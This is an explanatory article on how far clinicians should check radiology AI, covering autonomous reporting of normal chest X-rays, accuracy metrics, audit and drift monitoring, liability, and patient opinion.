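# Human Oversight of Clinical AI: Decision Support, Decision Replacement and AI-Only Reporting in Radiology

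## How scans are reported and where AI can enter

Radiology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from images such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Traditionally, a doctor or a specially trained radiographer is responsible for each report. Artificial intelligence (AI) can enter this process in two ways. In decision support, a clinician examines the case and makes the decision, using the AI's output as one input. In decision replacement, the AI's output takes effect without a clinician judging that case. The form of replacement closest to ordinary use is autonomous normal reporting, in which the AI issues the final report for scans it scores as clearly normal and sends all others to a clinician.

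Demand for scans is growing faster than the supply of people who can read them. The UK has unusually full figures. NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Statistical Release* (2026) counts 50.8 million imaging tests in England in the year to March 2026, of which about 8.0 million, or 16%, were plain chest X-rays. (*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at around 40%, which is much too high for England, where chest films make up about a third even of X-rays.) The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the UK's shortage of consultant radiologists at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, and forecasts 40% by 2030. Over the past five years, the number of complex scans, mostly CT and MRI, grew by 5.9% a year, while the consultant workforce grew by 3.9%. More than a million studies missed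 the 28-day reporting target in 2024/25. The College campaigns for more radiologists and measures the shortage against its own estimate of what safe care needs, but the missed targets do not depend on that estimate.

Radiologist staffing differs widely between countries. AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows* reports 103 radiologists per million people in the UK, compared with an EU average of 127. Bulgaria has 51 and Sweden has 270.

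So far AI has done little to close the gap. The Royal College of Radiologists found that three-quarters of UK radiology departments use it, but nearly three-quarters of those using it to help interpret images saw no change in workload. AI may not save radiologists much time if they must check its every output, which is a large part of why removing the check is appealing. But the possible time saving is smaller than 8 million films might suggest, because a chest X-ray can take far less time to report than a complex CT scan.

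### One chest X-ray, from request to report

Suppose a lifelong smoker sees a general practitioner (GP) about a cough and weight loss, and the GP requests a chest X-ray. GPs requested 27% of England's chest X-rays in March 2026. Under the Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025), the referrer must supply an accurate history and state the clinical question. Someone in the imaging department then decides whether the examination is justified by checking that the referrer is entitled to request it, the form is complete, and an X-ray could reasonably answer the question. When a test uses radiation, UK law reserves this decision for humans, according to the College's *The diagnostic radiology life cycle* (2025).

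A radiographer takes the image and checks that it is good enough to read. If the radiographer sees something critical, they alert a clinician straight away. Otherwise the image joins the worklist, the queue of studies waiting for a report.

A radiologist or reporting radiographer views the film beside the patient's earlier images and dictates a report. The report describes the findings, gives a diagnosis where possible and advises on what to do next. It should also answer the GP's question and acknowledge uncertainty. Nash and colleagues use the example of the smoker, who may still need a CT scan even if the film looks normal. Labelling an image normal therefore conveys less than a report, and software that only sorts images into normal and abnormal provides only the label.

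The report goes back to the GP, who is responsible for reading it, acting on it and telling the patient. NHS England's *Diagnostic imaging reporting turnaround times* allows 12 hours for an X-ray of an acutely ill patient, three days on the urgent cancer pathway and 28 days for a routine GP request. In March 2026, the median time to report a chest X-ray was two days, and 28% of chest X-rays were reported the same day.

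Knowable Magazine cites an average human error rate of 3% to 5% for diagnostic images, or about 40 million errors a year worldwide. A reporter can miss disease (a false negative) or report disease that isn't there (a false positive). A specialist team reviewing the images at a meeting, or a second specialist reading them, may find the error. The reporter then attaches an addendum, leaving the original text unchanged, and the hospital has to notify everyone who relied on the original report. Departments also run discrepancy audits, in which colleagues re-read past cases.

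### Two readers in breast screening

Double reading, in which two readers independently assess each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), is common in European breast screening. England's national guidance, *Breast screening* (2024), requires two readers but is less strict about their independence. The software has a "blind" setting that hides the first reader's opinion from the second, but services can leave it off. Even when it is on, the second reader may see that opinion in the paperwork.

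When the two readers disagree, a third reader or a small panel decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. This arbitration can spare healthy women a recall but cannot find cancers that both readers missed. Every reader must report at least 5,000 cases a year and take part in reviews of interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds.

Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, describes a UK analysis of 805,206 women at 33 screening centres, in which double reading with arbitration found more cancers and recalled fewer women than a single reader did. The programme pays for a second reading of every mammogram, although the first reader alone recalled only 4.76% of women. Screening is therefore a tempting place for AI, because a service could replace one of the two human readings and still have a human look at every woman's images.

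### Five places for AI, from most human judgement to least

The most limited use of AI is to reorder the worklist. Software scores each new study and moves the suspicious ones to the top, but a clinician still reads them all. About a quarter of UK departments do this. The review article *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) cites a simulation in which reordering cut the average delay for critical chest X-ray findings from 11.2 days to 2.7. In a live deployment, the delay for CT scans that showed a blood clot in the lungs fell by less, from 59.9 minutes to 47.6. Moving some studies up the list pushes others back, and another simulation found that the longest wait could grow unless the department added safeguards.

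The next group of tools marks regions on the image or attaches a confidence score to a finding. These tools guide the clinician's attention, but the clinician can see the whole image and writes the report. Help with interpretation is the most common use of AI in UK radiology, and 58% of departments use AI this way.

AI can also act as a second reader, and the same review describes two designs for this in mammography. In the first, the AI's opinion replaces the second human reading whenever it agrees with the first human, and only disagreements go to a second human. Researchers simulated this on more than 280,000 examinations and found that it could remove up to 87% of second human readings. The second design keeps both human readings and adds the AI's afterwards. If the AI flags a woman whom both humans have cleared, an arbitrator takes another look. In routine use, this design found 0.7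 to 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women.

AI can go further and draft the report for a clinician to sign, which 11% of UK departments have tried in some form. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* likens this to a senior radiologist verifying and editing a trainee's draft. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a set-up in which the draft reaches the reporting system in about three seconds, including copying and pasting, and the radiologist can then edit it. A systematic review, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, includes a large chest X-ray study in which raters accepted the AI's preliminary reports 70.5% of the time and radiologists' reports 73.3% of the time, which suggests that a busy reader would often find nothing to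 change.

In the most autonomous arrangement, the AI issues the report alone. Oxipit's ChestLink, the first product certified in Europe to do this, reports chest X-rays with no abnormality. Nash and colleagues propose a workflow for the UK in which the referring clinician could still ask a radiologist to review the X-ray.

### Support on paper, replacement in fact

AI use counts as decision support if a clinician judges the images before the report takes effect, and as decision replacement if no clinician does. Reordering scans, marking images and drafting reports are all support if a clinician then actually reads the scan. The mammography design in which AI replaces most second readings is also support, because one human still judges every case. Whether the report text is automated does not affect the classification. For example, NHS England lets departments send a standard automated report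 where an examination needs no formal one, but a clinician has still judged the film if an orthopaedic surgeon has interpreted it and written the result in the notes.

People often describe supervised AI as having a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve an output before it takes effect. Approving an output is much quicker than reviewing it, and a signature doesn't show whether the person judged the output or only approved it.

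Radiology had a clear example of nominal physician oversight before modern AI. *Atlanta Radiologist Sentenced to Prison* (US Department of Justice, 2011) describes a radiologist who signed more than 70,000 reports in eight months but viewed images fewer than 5,900 times, so he had not looked at the images for at least nine in ten reports. Assistants who were not qualified to interpret the films read them and wrote the reports, and employees sometimes signed with his password while he was on a plane. Hospitals believed they were buying a doctor's opinion. The computer's access records helped to convict him, although he had told staff to destroy and fake them. If an AI drafted the reports instead of the assistants, the same arrangement would pass for decision support in any written policy, even though the AI would in fact be replacing the radiologist's judgment.

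The Royal College of Radiologists tries to rule this out by requiring a named human author to review, verify and approve everything the AI contributes, and by barring AI-generated formats that "imply a degree of scrutiny that has not taken place". Fraud on the Atlanta scale is easy to recognise once someone has the logs. It is much harder to judge a radiologist who opens each image, glances at it and signs, because a log shows that the image was open but not what the radiologist made of it. Timing doesn't help much. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which readers spent 13.1 seconds on films without AI-detected abnormalities when unaided and 10.8 seconds with the AI. The 2.3-second difference could mean that they looked less carefully or that they worked more efficiently.

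### What the accuracy figures mean

Arguments about AI-only reporting rely on a few statistics, and one made-up example illustrates them all. In a set of 1,000 chest X-rays, 300 show something abnormal, so the prevalence of abnormality is 30%. The AI gives each X-ray a score from 0 to 100 and calls it normal if the score is below a threshold, known as the operating point, which is 10 in this example.

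Sensitivity is the share of abnormal scans that the AI flags as abnormal. If it flags 297 of 300 abnormal scans, its sensitivity is 99%. Specificity is the share of normal scans that it calls normal. If it calls 280 of 700 normal scans normal, its specificity is 40%. The negative predictive value is the share of "normal" calls that are correct. In this example, the AI calls 283 scans normal, including the 3 abnormal scans it missed, so its negative predictive value is 280 out of 283, or 98.9%.

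Moving the operating point trades one kind of error for the other. At a threshold of 20, the AI might clear 420 of the normal films but miss nine abnormal ones, so that specificity rises to 60% and sensitivity falls to 97%. Nash and colleagues report that in studies with thresholds set for autonomous use, sensitivity was above 99% and specificity was between 28% and 67%. In the example, that range would take between 196 and 469 normal films off the clinicians' worklist, which is a large difference for a department short of staff.

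The negative predictive value needs the most care because it depends on how common abnormalities are among the patients. If the same AI, at its original threshold, reads 1,000 films with a prevalence of 10%, it misses one abnormal film and clears 360 normal ones. Its negative predictive value rises to 99.7%, although the software has not improved. At that prevalence, a program that called every film normal would have a negative predictive value of 90%.

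All of these figures also depend on what counts as normal, and radiologists have no agreed definition. One study may classify a film showing an elderly patient's stable, long-standing lung changes as abnormal, while another classifies it as normal. Two products with the same reported sensitivity may therefore have been measured against quite different definitions.

### Checking each case or checking the system

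Per-case review means that a clinician looks at every case. System-level oversight means that people monitor the AI, audit its results and can stop it, without looking at every case. Breast screening already applies both kinds of oversight to its human readers. Two people read each mammogram, and once a year the readers compare their recall and cancer detection rates with national averages.

When AI reports normal scans alone, only system-level oversight is left, and it needs some changes. Ordinary discrepancy audits compare radiologists' reports, which these scans don't have. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the films the AI has called normal. This could also reveal drift, a change in the AI's accuracy after deployment caused by new scanners, patients or practices.

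The number of errors such an audit can catch depends on its size. In the first example above, the AI cleared 283 films, three of which were abnormal. If radiologists re-read a random tenth, or 28 films, the sample would include none of the three errors about 73% of the time. Over many thousands of films, the same audit would give a decent estimate of the error rate but would still leave out most of the patients with missed findings. A clinician who looks at every film could catch each error before the report goes out, but might not notice it.

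## The case for a clinician checking every result

The main professional bodies in radiology want clinicians to keep checking what AI produces, although they leave room for this to change. In its January 2026 position paper, *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare*, the Royal College of Radiologists describes autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced", and it reads UK radiation rules as forbidding it. In the consultation draft of *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows*, the College expects radiologists to keep issuing the report after a department brings in AI, and to keep medicolegal responsibility for it. A library bulletin, Latest Health News (2026), announced the final edition in October.

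In February 2026, the College, the Society of Radiographers and the Institute of Physics and Engineering in Medicine made a joint statement to the UK's medical device regulator, *Expert clinicians must be at the forefront of AI healthcare revolution*. They say AI must "enhance, not replace, clinical expertise" and want clinicians to retain "oversight throughout". That phrase covers the whole life of a product, from the evidence before sale to the monitoring afterwards, so a department could arguably comply through system-level oversight alone.

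Radiologists had considered AI-only normal reports before this. In *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (2024), Brady, Allen and colleagues wrote on behalf of radiology societies in the US, Canada, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, when a few autonomous products had approval in limited markets. They argued that even calling a scan normal or stable can have dramatic consequences for a patient, and suspected that such decisions would need "human co-supervision for some time". They do not appear to have ruled out autonomous AI, since they also listed what it would require, including strict performance standards, continuous monitoring and a quick way to switch it off. Later that year, the *Autonomous AI Position Paper* (2024) from RANZCR, the Australian and New Zealand college, also supported keeping a human in the loop.

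The College holds as a general principle that regulators should demand more evidence for tasks that are more autonomous or could affect patients more. Anyone who wants to remove the clinician must therefore provide that evidence, and until they do, a department's clinicians should read every scan, including the ones that look easy. But this argument no longer applies once the evidence exists. It also relies on the present arrangement being a safe default, which is questionable when more than a million UK studies a year miss their reporting target. The College's other arguments depend less on the AI's accuracy.

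### A report answers a question about a patient

A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if his chest X-ray is clear. In draft reporting standards, the Royal College of Radiologists asks reporters to address both the referrer's stated and implied questions, convey the test's sensitivity if needed, and comment on any need for further tests.

If an AI reported only "normal", it could be right about the film and still leave the GP wrongly reassured. This problem would not show up in the usual accuracy figures, because researchers would count the film as correctly reported normal.

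Context can also change how a radiologist reads an image. The College points out that human readers consider symptoms, earlier images, blood tests and pathology reports. A faint shadow might pass as normal on a single film but look worrying if it was absent a year ago. Brady and colleagues add that people who understand the clinical situation are more likely to notice when an AI's output doesn't fit it.

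This would justify reading every film only if context mattered in cases that a department couldn't pick out beforehand. The smoker is easy to pick out, because his symptoms should be on the request form. A department could send patients with weight loss or an earlier abnormal film to a radiologist and leave the others to the AI. The smoker's GP, who has met him, may also order a CT scan without prompting. If the form says only "cough", a radiologist won't know about his weight loss either, unless they open his medical record.

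Much of this argument supports having someone read the request, which is a smaller job than reading the film. It also depends on radiologists usually giving the advice. The College's draft allows short reports, such as those for plain films, to omit a conclusion, where the advice would normally go. A department could find out how much advice it stands to lose by counting its reports on clear films in high-risk patients that recommend anything further.

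### Findings the tool cannot detect

An AI tool is designed to detect particular abnormalities, and the College wants the tool's supplier to declare which ones. For a CT scan of the head, the list might include bleeding, a skull fracture and a stroke. If the tool finds nothing, the scan may still show something that isn't on the list. Radiologists have a wider duty. In its draft standards, the College tells them to review "non-target and adjacent organ systems", which on a chest X-ray could mean noticing a broken shoulder or free gas under the diaphragm.

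Readers also overlook things they aren't looking for. The Royal College of Radiologists' *The Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025) describes a case study at Dublin's Mater hospital, which introduced AI to find unsuspected blood clots in the lungs on CT scans done for other reasons. Detection rose from 0.35% to 0.63% of scans, so the radiologists had probably been missing many clots, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The AI was no substitute for the radiologists, because on its own it found only 66% of the clots they eventually diagnosed.

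Reading every film is justified only if important unlisted findings are reasonably common among the films that the AI calls clearly normal, and if readers spot them. If one cleared film in 1,000 showed such a finding and readers noticed half of them, a department that cleared 10,000 films a year would help five patients a year by reading them all. At about 13 seconds a film, the unaided reading time in the study of 18,680 X-rays, this would take about 36 hours, plus the time to open each case and sign the report. Many departments would consider that well worth doing. If the rate were one in 20,000, the same work would help one patient every four years.

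Defenders of AI-only reporting can reply that a tool meant to work alone should cover a much wider range of abnormalities and refer anything it doesn't recognize to a human. Radiologists could test whether a tool does this by re-reading a large sample of the films it clears, without having to re-read every film indefinitely.

### Readers as a warning system

Drift can be sudden. Brady and colleagues cite a breast-screening tool whose recall rate changed substantially after an update, so its users had to reset the threshold.

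They also explain that a department can detect drift by comparing the AI's output with the radiologist's final report on each scan and investigating when disagreements increase. In their hypothetical example, a tool for detecting brain bleeds gets worse on one CT scanner after that scanner's software changes. If the AI reported normal films alone, the department couldn't make this comparison for those films. It might not want to rely on the manufacturer instead. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does AI toll the beginning of the end for chest x-ray reporting?* (2026) reports a talk by Fergus Gleeson of Oxford University Hospitals, who said that developers' monitoring of their own products after sale didn't work well.

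Random audits of the cleared films, which Brady and colleagues also suggest, would reveal drift more slowly than checking every film. If an AI clears 200 films a week and a new scanner raises the share of wrongly cleared films from 1% to 5%, radiologists who read everything could find about ten errors in the first week. With a 10% sample, they would need about ten weeks to find that many, and by then the AI would have wrongly cleared about 100 films, 90 of them outside the sample. Staff would probably become suspicious sooner, but some patients would already have gone home with the wrong result.

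A department could shorten the delay by reading every film for a few weeks after any change of scanner or software. Brady and colleagues also suggest regularly running the AI on a fixed set of films with known answers. This would expose a bad update but not a problem with a new scanner, because the test films would stay the same. Drift therefore justifies reading every film for limited periods. It would justify reading every film permanently if tools often changed suddenly and without warning, and College members do complain about unannounced updates.

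The warning system also works only if readers form their own opinions. If they tend to go along with the AI, their reports will keep matching its output even as both get worse.

### Someone to answer for the report

Under the College's draft standards, a report must carry its author's name, professional status and registration number. A GP puzzled by the wording can ring the author, and a patient can complain to the author's professional regulator if the report was careless. Much less of this is possible with an AI, because many of these systems give doctors little or no insight into how they reached a conclusion.

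Some College members believe that a clinician should always bear some responsibility, however much the AI contributed. Gleeson expects this in practice: "If you act on an algorithm and something goes wrong, you will be responsible". The College hasn't settled the question for autonomous AI, and mentions proposals that would make the manufacturer solely liable.

Accountability requires per-case review only if the accountable person must look at the film before the report goes out. A hospital could instead name a consultant to answer for all the AI's normal reports. That consultant would approve the operating point, read the audits and have the power to stop the system. If a GP rang about a patient, the consultant could open the film and explain it then.

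The consultant couldn't explain a clinician's judgment if no clinician had read the film. After a missed cancer, a family may find "I looked and did not see it" easier to accept than "no one looked", even if the medical outcome is the same. Whether that difference justifies a radiologist's time on every film depends partly on what patients want.

### What patients want

The Royal College of Radiologists' main evidence on this is an online panel poll that J.L. Partners conducted for it from 12 to 15 December 2024. The sample was 1,021 adults in Great Britain, weighted to match the population, with a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points. The College published the full results, including people's choice of which of five statements was closest to their view.

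| Statement (shortened) | Share |
|---|---|
| The radiologist examines the scan, using AI as a tool | 39% |
| AI works independently, but a doctor checks its results afterwards | 36% |
| Doctors examine scans without AI | 13% |
| AI examines scans and detects illness without radiologists' input | 5% |
| Don't know | 7% |

The College's 2026 position paper says that 80% of respondents support AI in radiology as long as there is enough clinical oversight. That figure matches the sum of the three answers that involve AI, so it includes the 5% who chose AI without radiologists. The share who wanted both AI and a doctor was 75%, still a large majority.

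The poll is weaker evidence about autonomous normal reporting, because it didn't ask about clearly normal scans. The option that 5% chose describes an AI that examines scans and detects illness by itself, which is a much bigger job. People were also less hostile to AI when they didn't have to choose one option. Asked how they would feel about AI analysing scans "instead of a human radiologist", 37% were comfortable and 35% were uncomfortable. For AI working alongside a radiologist, the figures were 54% and 17%. Many people seem to prefer having a radiologist involved but would accept AI working without one.

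Respondents worried most that AI would make mistakes and doctors would blindly follow it, and 31% put this among their two greatest concerns. Requiring a doctor to check every result does little to address that worry.

A survey of 1,041 radiology patients at Beaumont Hospital in Dublin is better evidence for having a clinician check every result. Morton reports in *Patients support AI in radiology, but not as a standalone reader* that most would not agree to AI as the only reader of their images even if it were quicker, more efficient and more accurate. So better test results wouldn't answer their objection. The patients came from a single hospital, but the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare also found that public support depended on human oversight, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI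 regulation* (2026).

These preferences would justify having a radiologist read every scan only if patients still held them for clearly normal scans and after being told honestly about the drawbacks, such as a longer wait for results. Even then, a majority's wish for a radiologist is a poor reason to impose one on patients who would rather have a quick answer. A department could let each patient choose. In the College's poll, 34% of people ranked the ability to opt out of AI among their three highest priorities, and many of the Dublin patients wanted to give written consent. But if most patients chose a radiologist, as the Dublin answers suggest they might, AI-only reporting would save the department much less work than expected from its accuracy figures.

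## The case that the checking clinician is a weak safeguard

A clinician's check protects patients only if the clinician can tell when the AI is wrong and is free to act on it. David Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *Clinician in the loop* (BMJ, 2026) that patients cannot count on either. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that this gives busy clinicians a second job, finding and correcting the mistakes of software whose workings they can't inspect, and that it moves responsibility for the software's safety from its developers to doctors.

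### The thyroid nodule

In their example, a doctor examines a patient's thyroid, a gland in the neck, by ultrasound. The doctor finds a nodule and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer.

If the doctor accepts the AI's cancer warning and the nodule is a cyst, the patient goes through unnecessary and possibly harmful care, probably starting with a biopsy. The doctor loses very little, because a biopsy after a warning looks like caution. If the doctor overrides the AI, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the AI was right, the patient's cancer is diagnosed late and the doctor may be liable for the delay. Doctors therefore have a reason to go along with the AI even when they disagree with it.

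Pressure to accept the AI's output is a problem only if doctors are often right when they disagree with it. If the AI judged such nodules better than doctors do, the pressure would help patients. But the pressure is the same whether the tool is good or bad, so it could lead doctors to accept the output regardless of what the ultrasound shows.

The incentives are different when an AI calls a chest X-ray normal. A radiologist who disagrees has to describe the finding and perhaps recommend a CT scan, which takes longer than signing. But a radiologist who signs may be liable if the AI has missed a cancer. Fear of liability therefore encourages doctors to accept an AI's warnings and doubt its reassurances, and both lead to more tests. The thyroid example is better evidence that supervised AI could cause overtreatment than that doctors would fail to catch disease the AI missed.

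The claim about developers also fits some tools better than others. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that diagnostic AI in radiology counts as medical device software, so its developers answer to a regulator. Hospitals often build their own risk scores for emergency departments, and these are often unregulated, in which case the clinician may be the only check.

### Who takes the blame

Ben Green, who studies public algorithms at the University of Michigan, had already made a similar argument about governments. His paper *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents, many about courts, policing and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human input. An agency can avoid the restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone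 rubber-stamp each one, and none of the seven documents that require meaningful input defines it.

Green found that most research shows people oversee algorithms badly, sometimes trusting them too much and sometimes wrongly overriding them. Police in London believed that a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode advice to release defendants before trial, and their decisions were usually worse when they did.

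He also argues that requiring oversight makes a poor tool look safe enough to adopt and then shifts the blame to whoever was using it. Police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

These findings may not carry over to radiology. Many of Green's officials were predicting what someone would do, whereas radiologists interpret images, which they have trained for years to do. Even among officials there were exceptions, such as the child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their tool's errors.

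*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator can absorb the blame for a system's failure and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water. Early headlines blamed human error, but the operators had no direct gauge of the water level and inferred it from a tank whose level was misleading. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control, killing all 228 people on board. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other planes.

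Elish also gives a medical counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame fell on its manufacturer. The technicians could not have known about the overdoses, because the machine indicated that it had delivered no dose. A radiologist who signs a wrong report has a weaker defence, because anyone can look at the image afterwards and point to the missed tumour.

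In *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) extend Elish's idea from public blame to legal liability in England and Wales. A patient who sues the developer has to prove a defect in software that few people understand, and software sold without hardware may not legally count as a product. Suing the doctor for negligence is much easier. The hospital usually pays, but only after the doctor is found to be at fault.

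### One reporting session

Several groups have tried to list what an overseer needs. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) list the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see when to use it, self-control (which includes being able to keep paying attention), and the intention to reduce risk. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that also lists time as a requirement. The thyroid example suggests that overseers also need to be able to override the AI without penalty.

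Suppose a radiologist spends a session checking the 283 films that the AI classified as normal in the earlier example, three of which are abnormal. The AI has drafted a normal report for each film, which the radiologist can sign or change.

A radiologist can spot errors more easily than most overseers can. A judge can't see whether a defendant will reoffend, but a radiologist can look at the film and compare it with earlier ones. How much this helps depends on which errors the AI makes. A second look will find few of the faint shadows that people also miss, but a radiologist will probably notice a broken shoulder that the AI missed because nobody designed it to look for one.

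Time is scarcer. In the study of 18,680 chest X-rays, readers using AI spent an average of 10.8 seconds on films in which the AI had found nothing. At that speed, viewing all 283 films would take about 51 minutes, plus the time to open and sign each one. The radiologist doesn't know which three films need a longer look, so spending twice as long on those three would mean doing the same for all 283, adding another 51 minutes while other patients' scans wait. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, warns that people rely too much on automation when they are short of time or have a heavy workload. The radiologist may also struggle to stay attentive through 280 correct drafts.

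The radiologist has full control over each report but little over the AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats retraining the AI as part of system-level oversight, which may be someone else's job. A radiologist might correct the same mistake every week for a year and the AI would keep making it, unless the department collects those corrections and someone has the authority to act on them.

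Changing a draft takes time, so a department that counts reports per hour would in effect penalise radiologists for doing it, even though no rule does. Signing also carries a risk of blame if the AI is wrong. In a UK interview study, *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a doctor who signs treatment orders asked about this: "how much of that blame falls on the developers?"

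### Improve the review, or stop relying on it

Time is the most likely of these conditions to be missing. A hospital could provide it by giving radiologists fewer films per session, but this would use up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

Some critics want improvements of this kind. The law professor Nicholson Price thinks that supervising clinicians are often unavailable, ineffective or both, according to Michigan Law. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) explains that he wants hospitals to give them clear and limited roles for now, with training and support. Lawton and colleagues would have the AI highlight relevant data or predict the results of different treatments instead of giving a verdict to accept or reject. Most radiology AI already works roughly this way.

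Another idea is to make clinicians commit to an opinion before they see the AI's. Green considered this promising, but *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a trial with 48 physicians in which it didn't help. Green also doubts that better training or design could fix the underlying problem, which is that organisations adopt an algorithm because it outperforms their staff in some way, and then ask the same staff to judge its work.

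The other conclusion is that hospitals should stop relying on the check, and that the organisations that make and buy the AI should take on the main duties. Before a government agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that staff can oversee it, and then to win public approval. For hospital AI, *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes that developers document a tool's limitations and validate its updates, while hospitals test it locally, monitor it and respond to incidents. Clinicians would still interpret its output for each patient. According to a summary by Pakenham-Walsh (2026) in *Who's really in the loop?*, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues go further in the Lancet and want legal liability to move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy these tools.

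Medical Protection (2025), which indemnifies doctors, warns that treating the human as the ultimate safeguard means "overestimating human reliability". The warning may well be right, but both the organisation and the doctors it covers would benefit if claims were brought against others instead.

Neither conclusion shows that AI should report alone. A hospital could accept more of the liability and still have a radiologist read every film. And if an AI is too inaccurate to work unchecked, a weak check is a reason not to use it at all. Green says governments shouldn't respond to his findings by simply removing the human. He would allow decisions made mostly or solely by an algorithm where the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. Films that are clearly normal might qualify, but some of them need more than the label "normal", as with the smoker whose clear X-ray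 doesn't rule out cancer.

### What an imperfect check is worth

Defenders of the clinician's check can accept much of this criticism and still want to keep the check, since a safeguard that often fails may prevent some harm. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which human operators caught a system's errors.

Other defences are less helpful here. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, a guide for hospital doctors, calls an "effective" human in the loop the best way to keep patients safe, but the dispute is over whether the human is effective. Despite its title, *Human-in-the-Loop as a Safety Guardrail*, a letter by Zablah, Molina and Garcia-Loureiro (2026), is about the computing power that medical language models need and doesn't discuss that question. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports that two physicians,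 Parsons and Rodman, want humans to remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. Their argument doesn't depend on doctors catching errors, but it is weaker for a normal film that leads to no treatment.

The value of an imperfect check depends on which errors it catches, which it introduces and how long it takes. Suppose the radiologist in the session above finds one of the three abnormal films and wrongly changes 2% of the 280 correct drafts. One patient benefits, and about six have needless follow-up. Most people would accept that trade if the abnormality is an early lung cancer, but not if it is an old scar. The radiologist could also have spent those 51 minutes on scans that nobody had looked at yet.

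Critics would add that some harm doesn't show up in the session. If managers buy a weaker tool or skip the audits because a doctor signs every report, the check could do more harm than good. Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which would account for all of these effects.

Researchers could settle part of the dispute with past reports. They would take 10,000 films that an AI had classified as normal and that clinicians had then reported in ordinary working conditions. A panel would establish what each film showed, using later scans where possible. At the error rate in the example, the AI would have missed something on about 106 films. If clinicians had caught around a third of these errors, the study would measure that share to within about nine percentage points. It would also show how serious the caught errors were and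 how often clinicians had changed a correct result.

The case for keeping clinicians would be strong if they caught most of the serious misses and raised few false alarms. If they caught hardly any, researchers could then test whether giving some readers more time per film helped. If it didn't, that would also count against improving the review. It would be harder to find out whether the check makes hospitals careless. Researchers would have to compare the tools and audits of hospitals that review every case with those of hospitals that don't, and the two groups probably differ in many other ways.

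## The case for letting AI report clearly normal scans alone

A department that doubts its clinicians can check an AI properly could stop asking them to check everything. In July 2025, Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued in the journal *Radiology* for role separation, in which the AI and the radiologist do different work instead of both examining the same images. The journal's publisher, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes three versions in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. In the first, the AI goes first, for example by gathering the patient's history before a radiologist interprets the scan. In the second, the radiologist goes first and the AI drafts the report. Both are decision support. In the third, called case allocation, the department sorts its scans and the AI handles some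 of them alone, for example by clearing normal results and passing the rest to a radiologist.

In *Getting Along With AI* (Orenstein, 2025), Rajpurkar argues for separating the work of AI and radiologists because radiologists working alongside AI sometimes defer to it too much and sometimes dismiss its correct findings, so the pair often does worse than expected. He and Topol want hospitals to run pilots that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes, and they don't recommend full automation. Rajpurkar co-founded a2z Radiology AI, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. He also told Orenstein that his evidence comes from fairly narrow tools and that broader ones might work better with radiologists, so his argument for separation could weaken as AI improves.

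Curtis Langlotz of Stanford disagrees with much of this. He believes people and AI do better together than apart, and he takes studies that found otherwise as evidence of a need for training. Yet he too thinks AI may work best without oversight in some screening settings, when a scan is "almost certainly normal".

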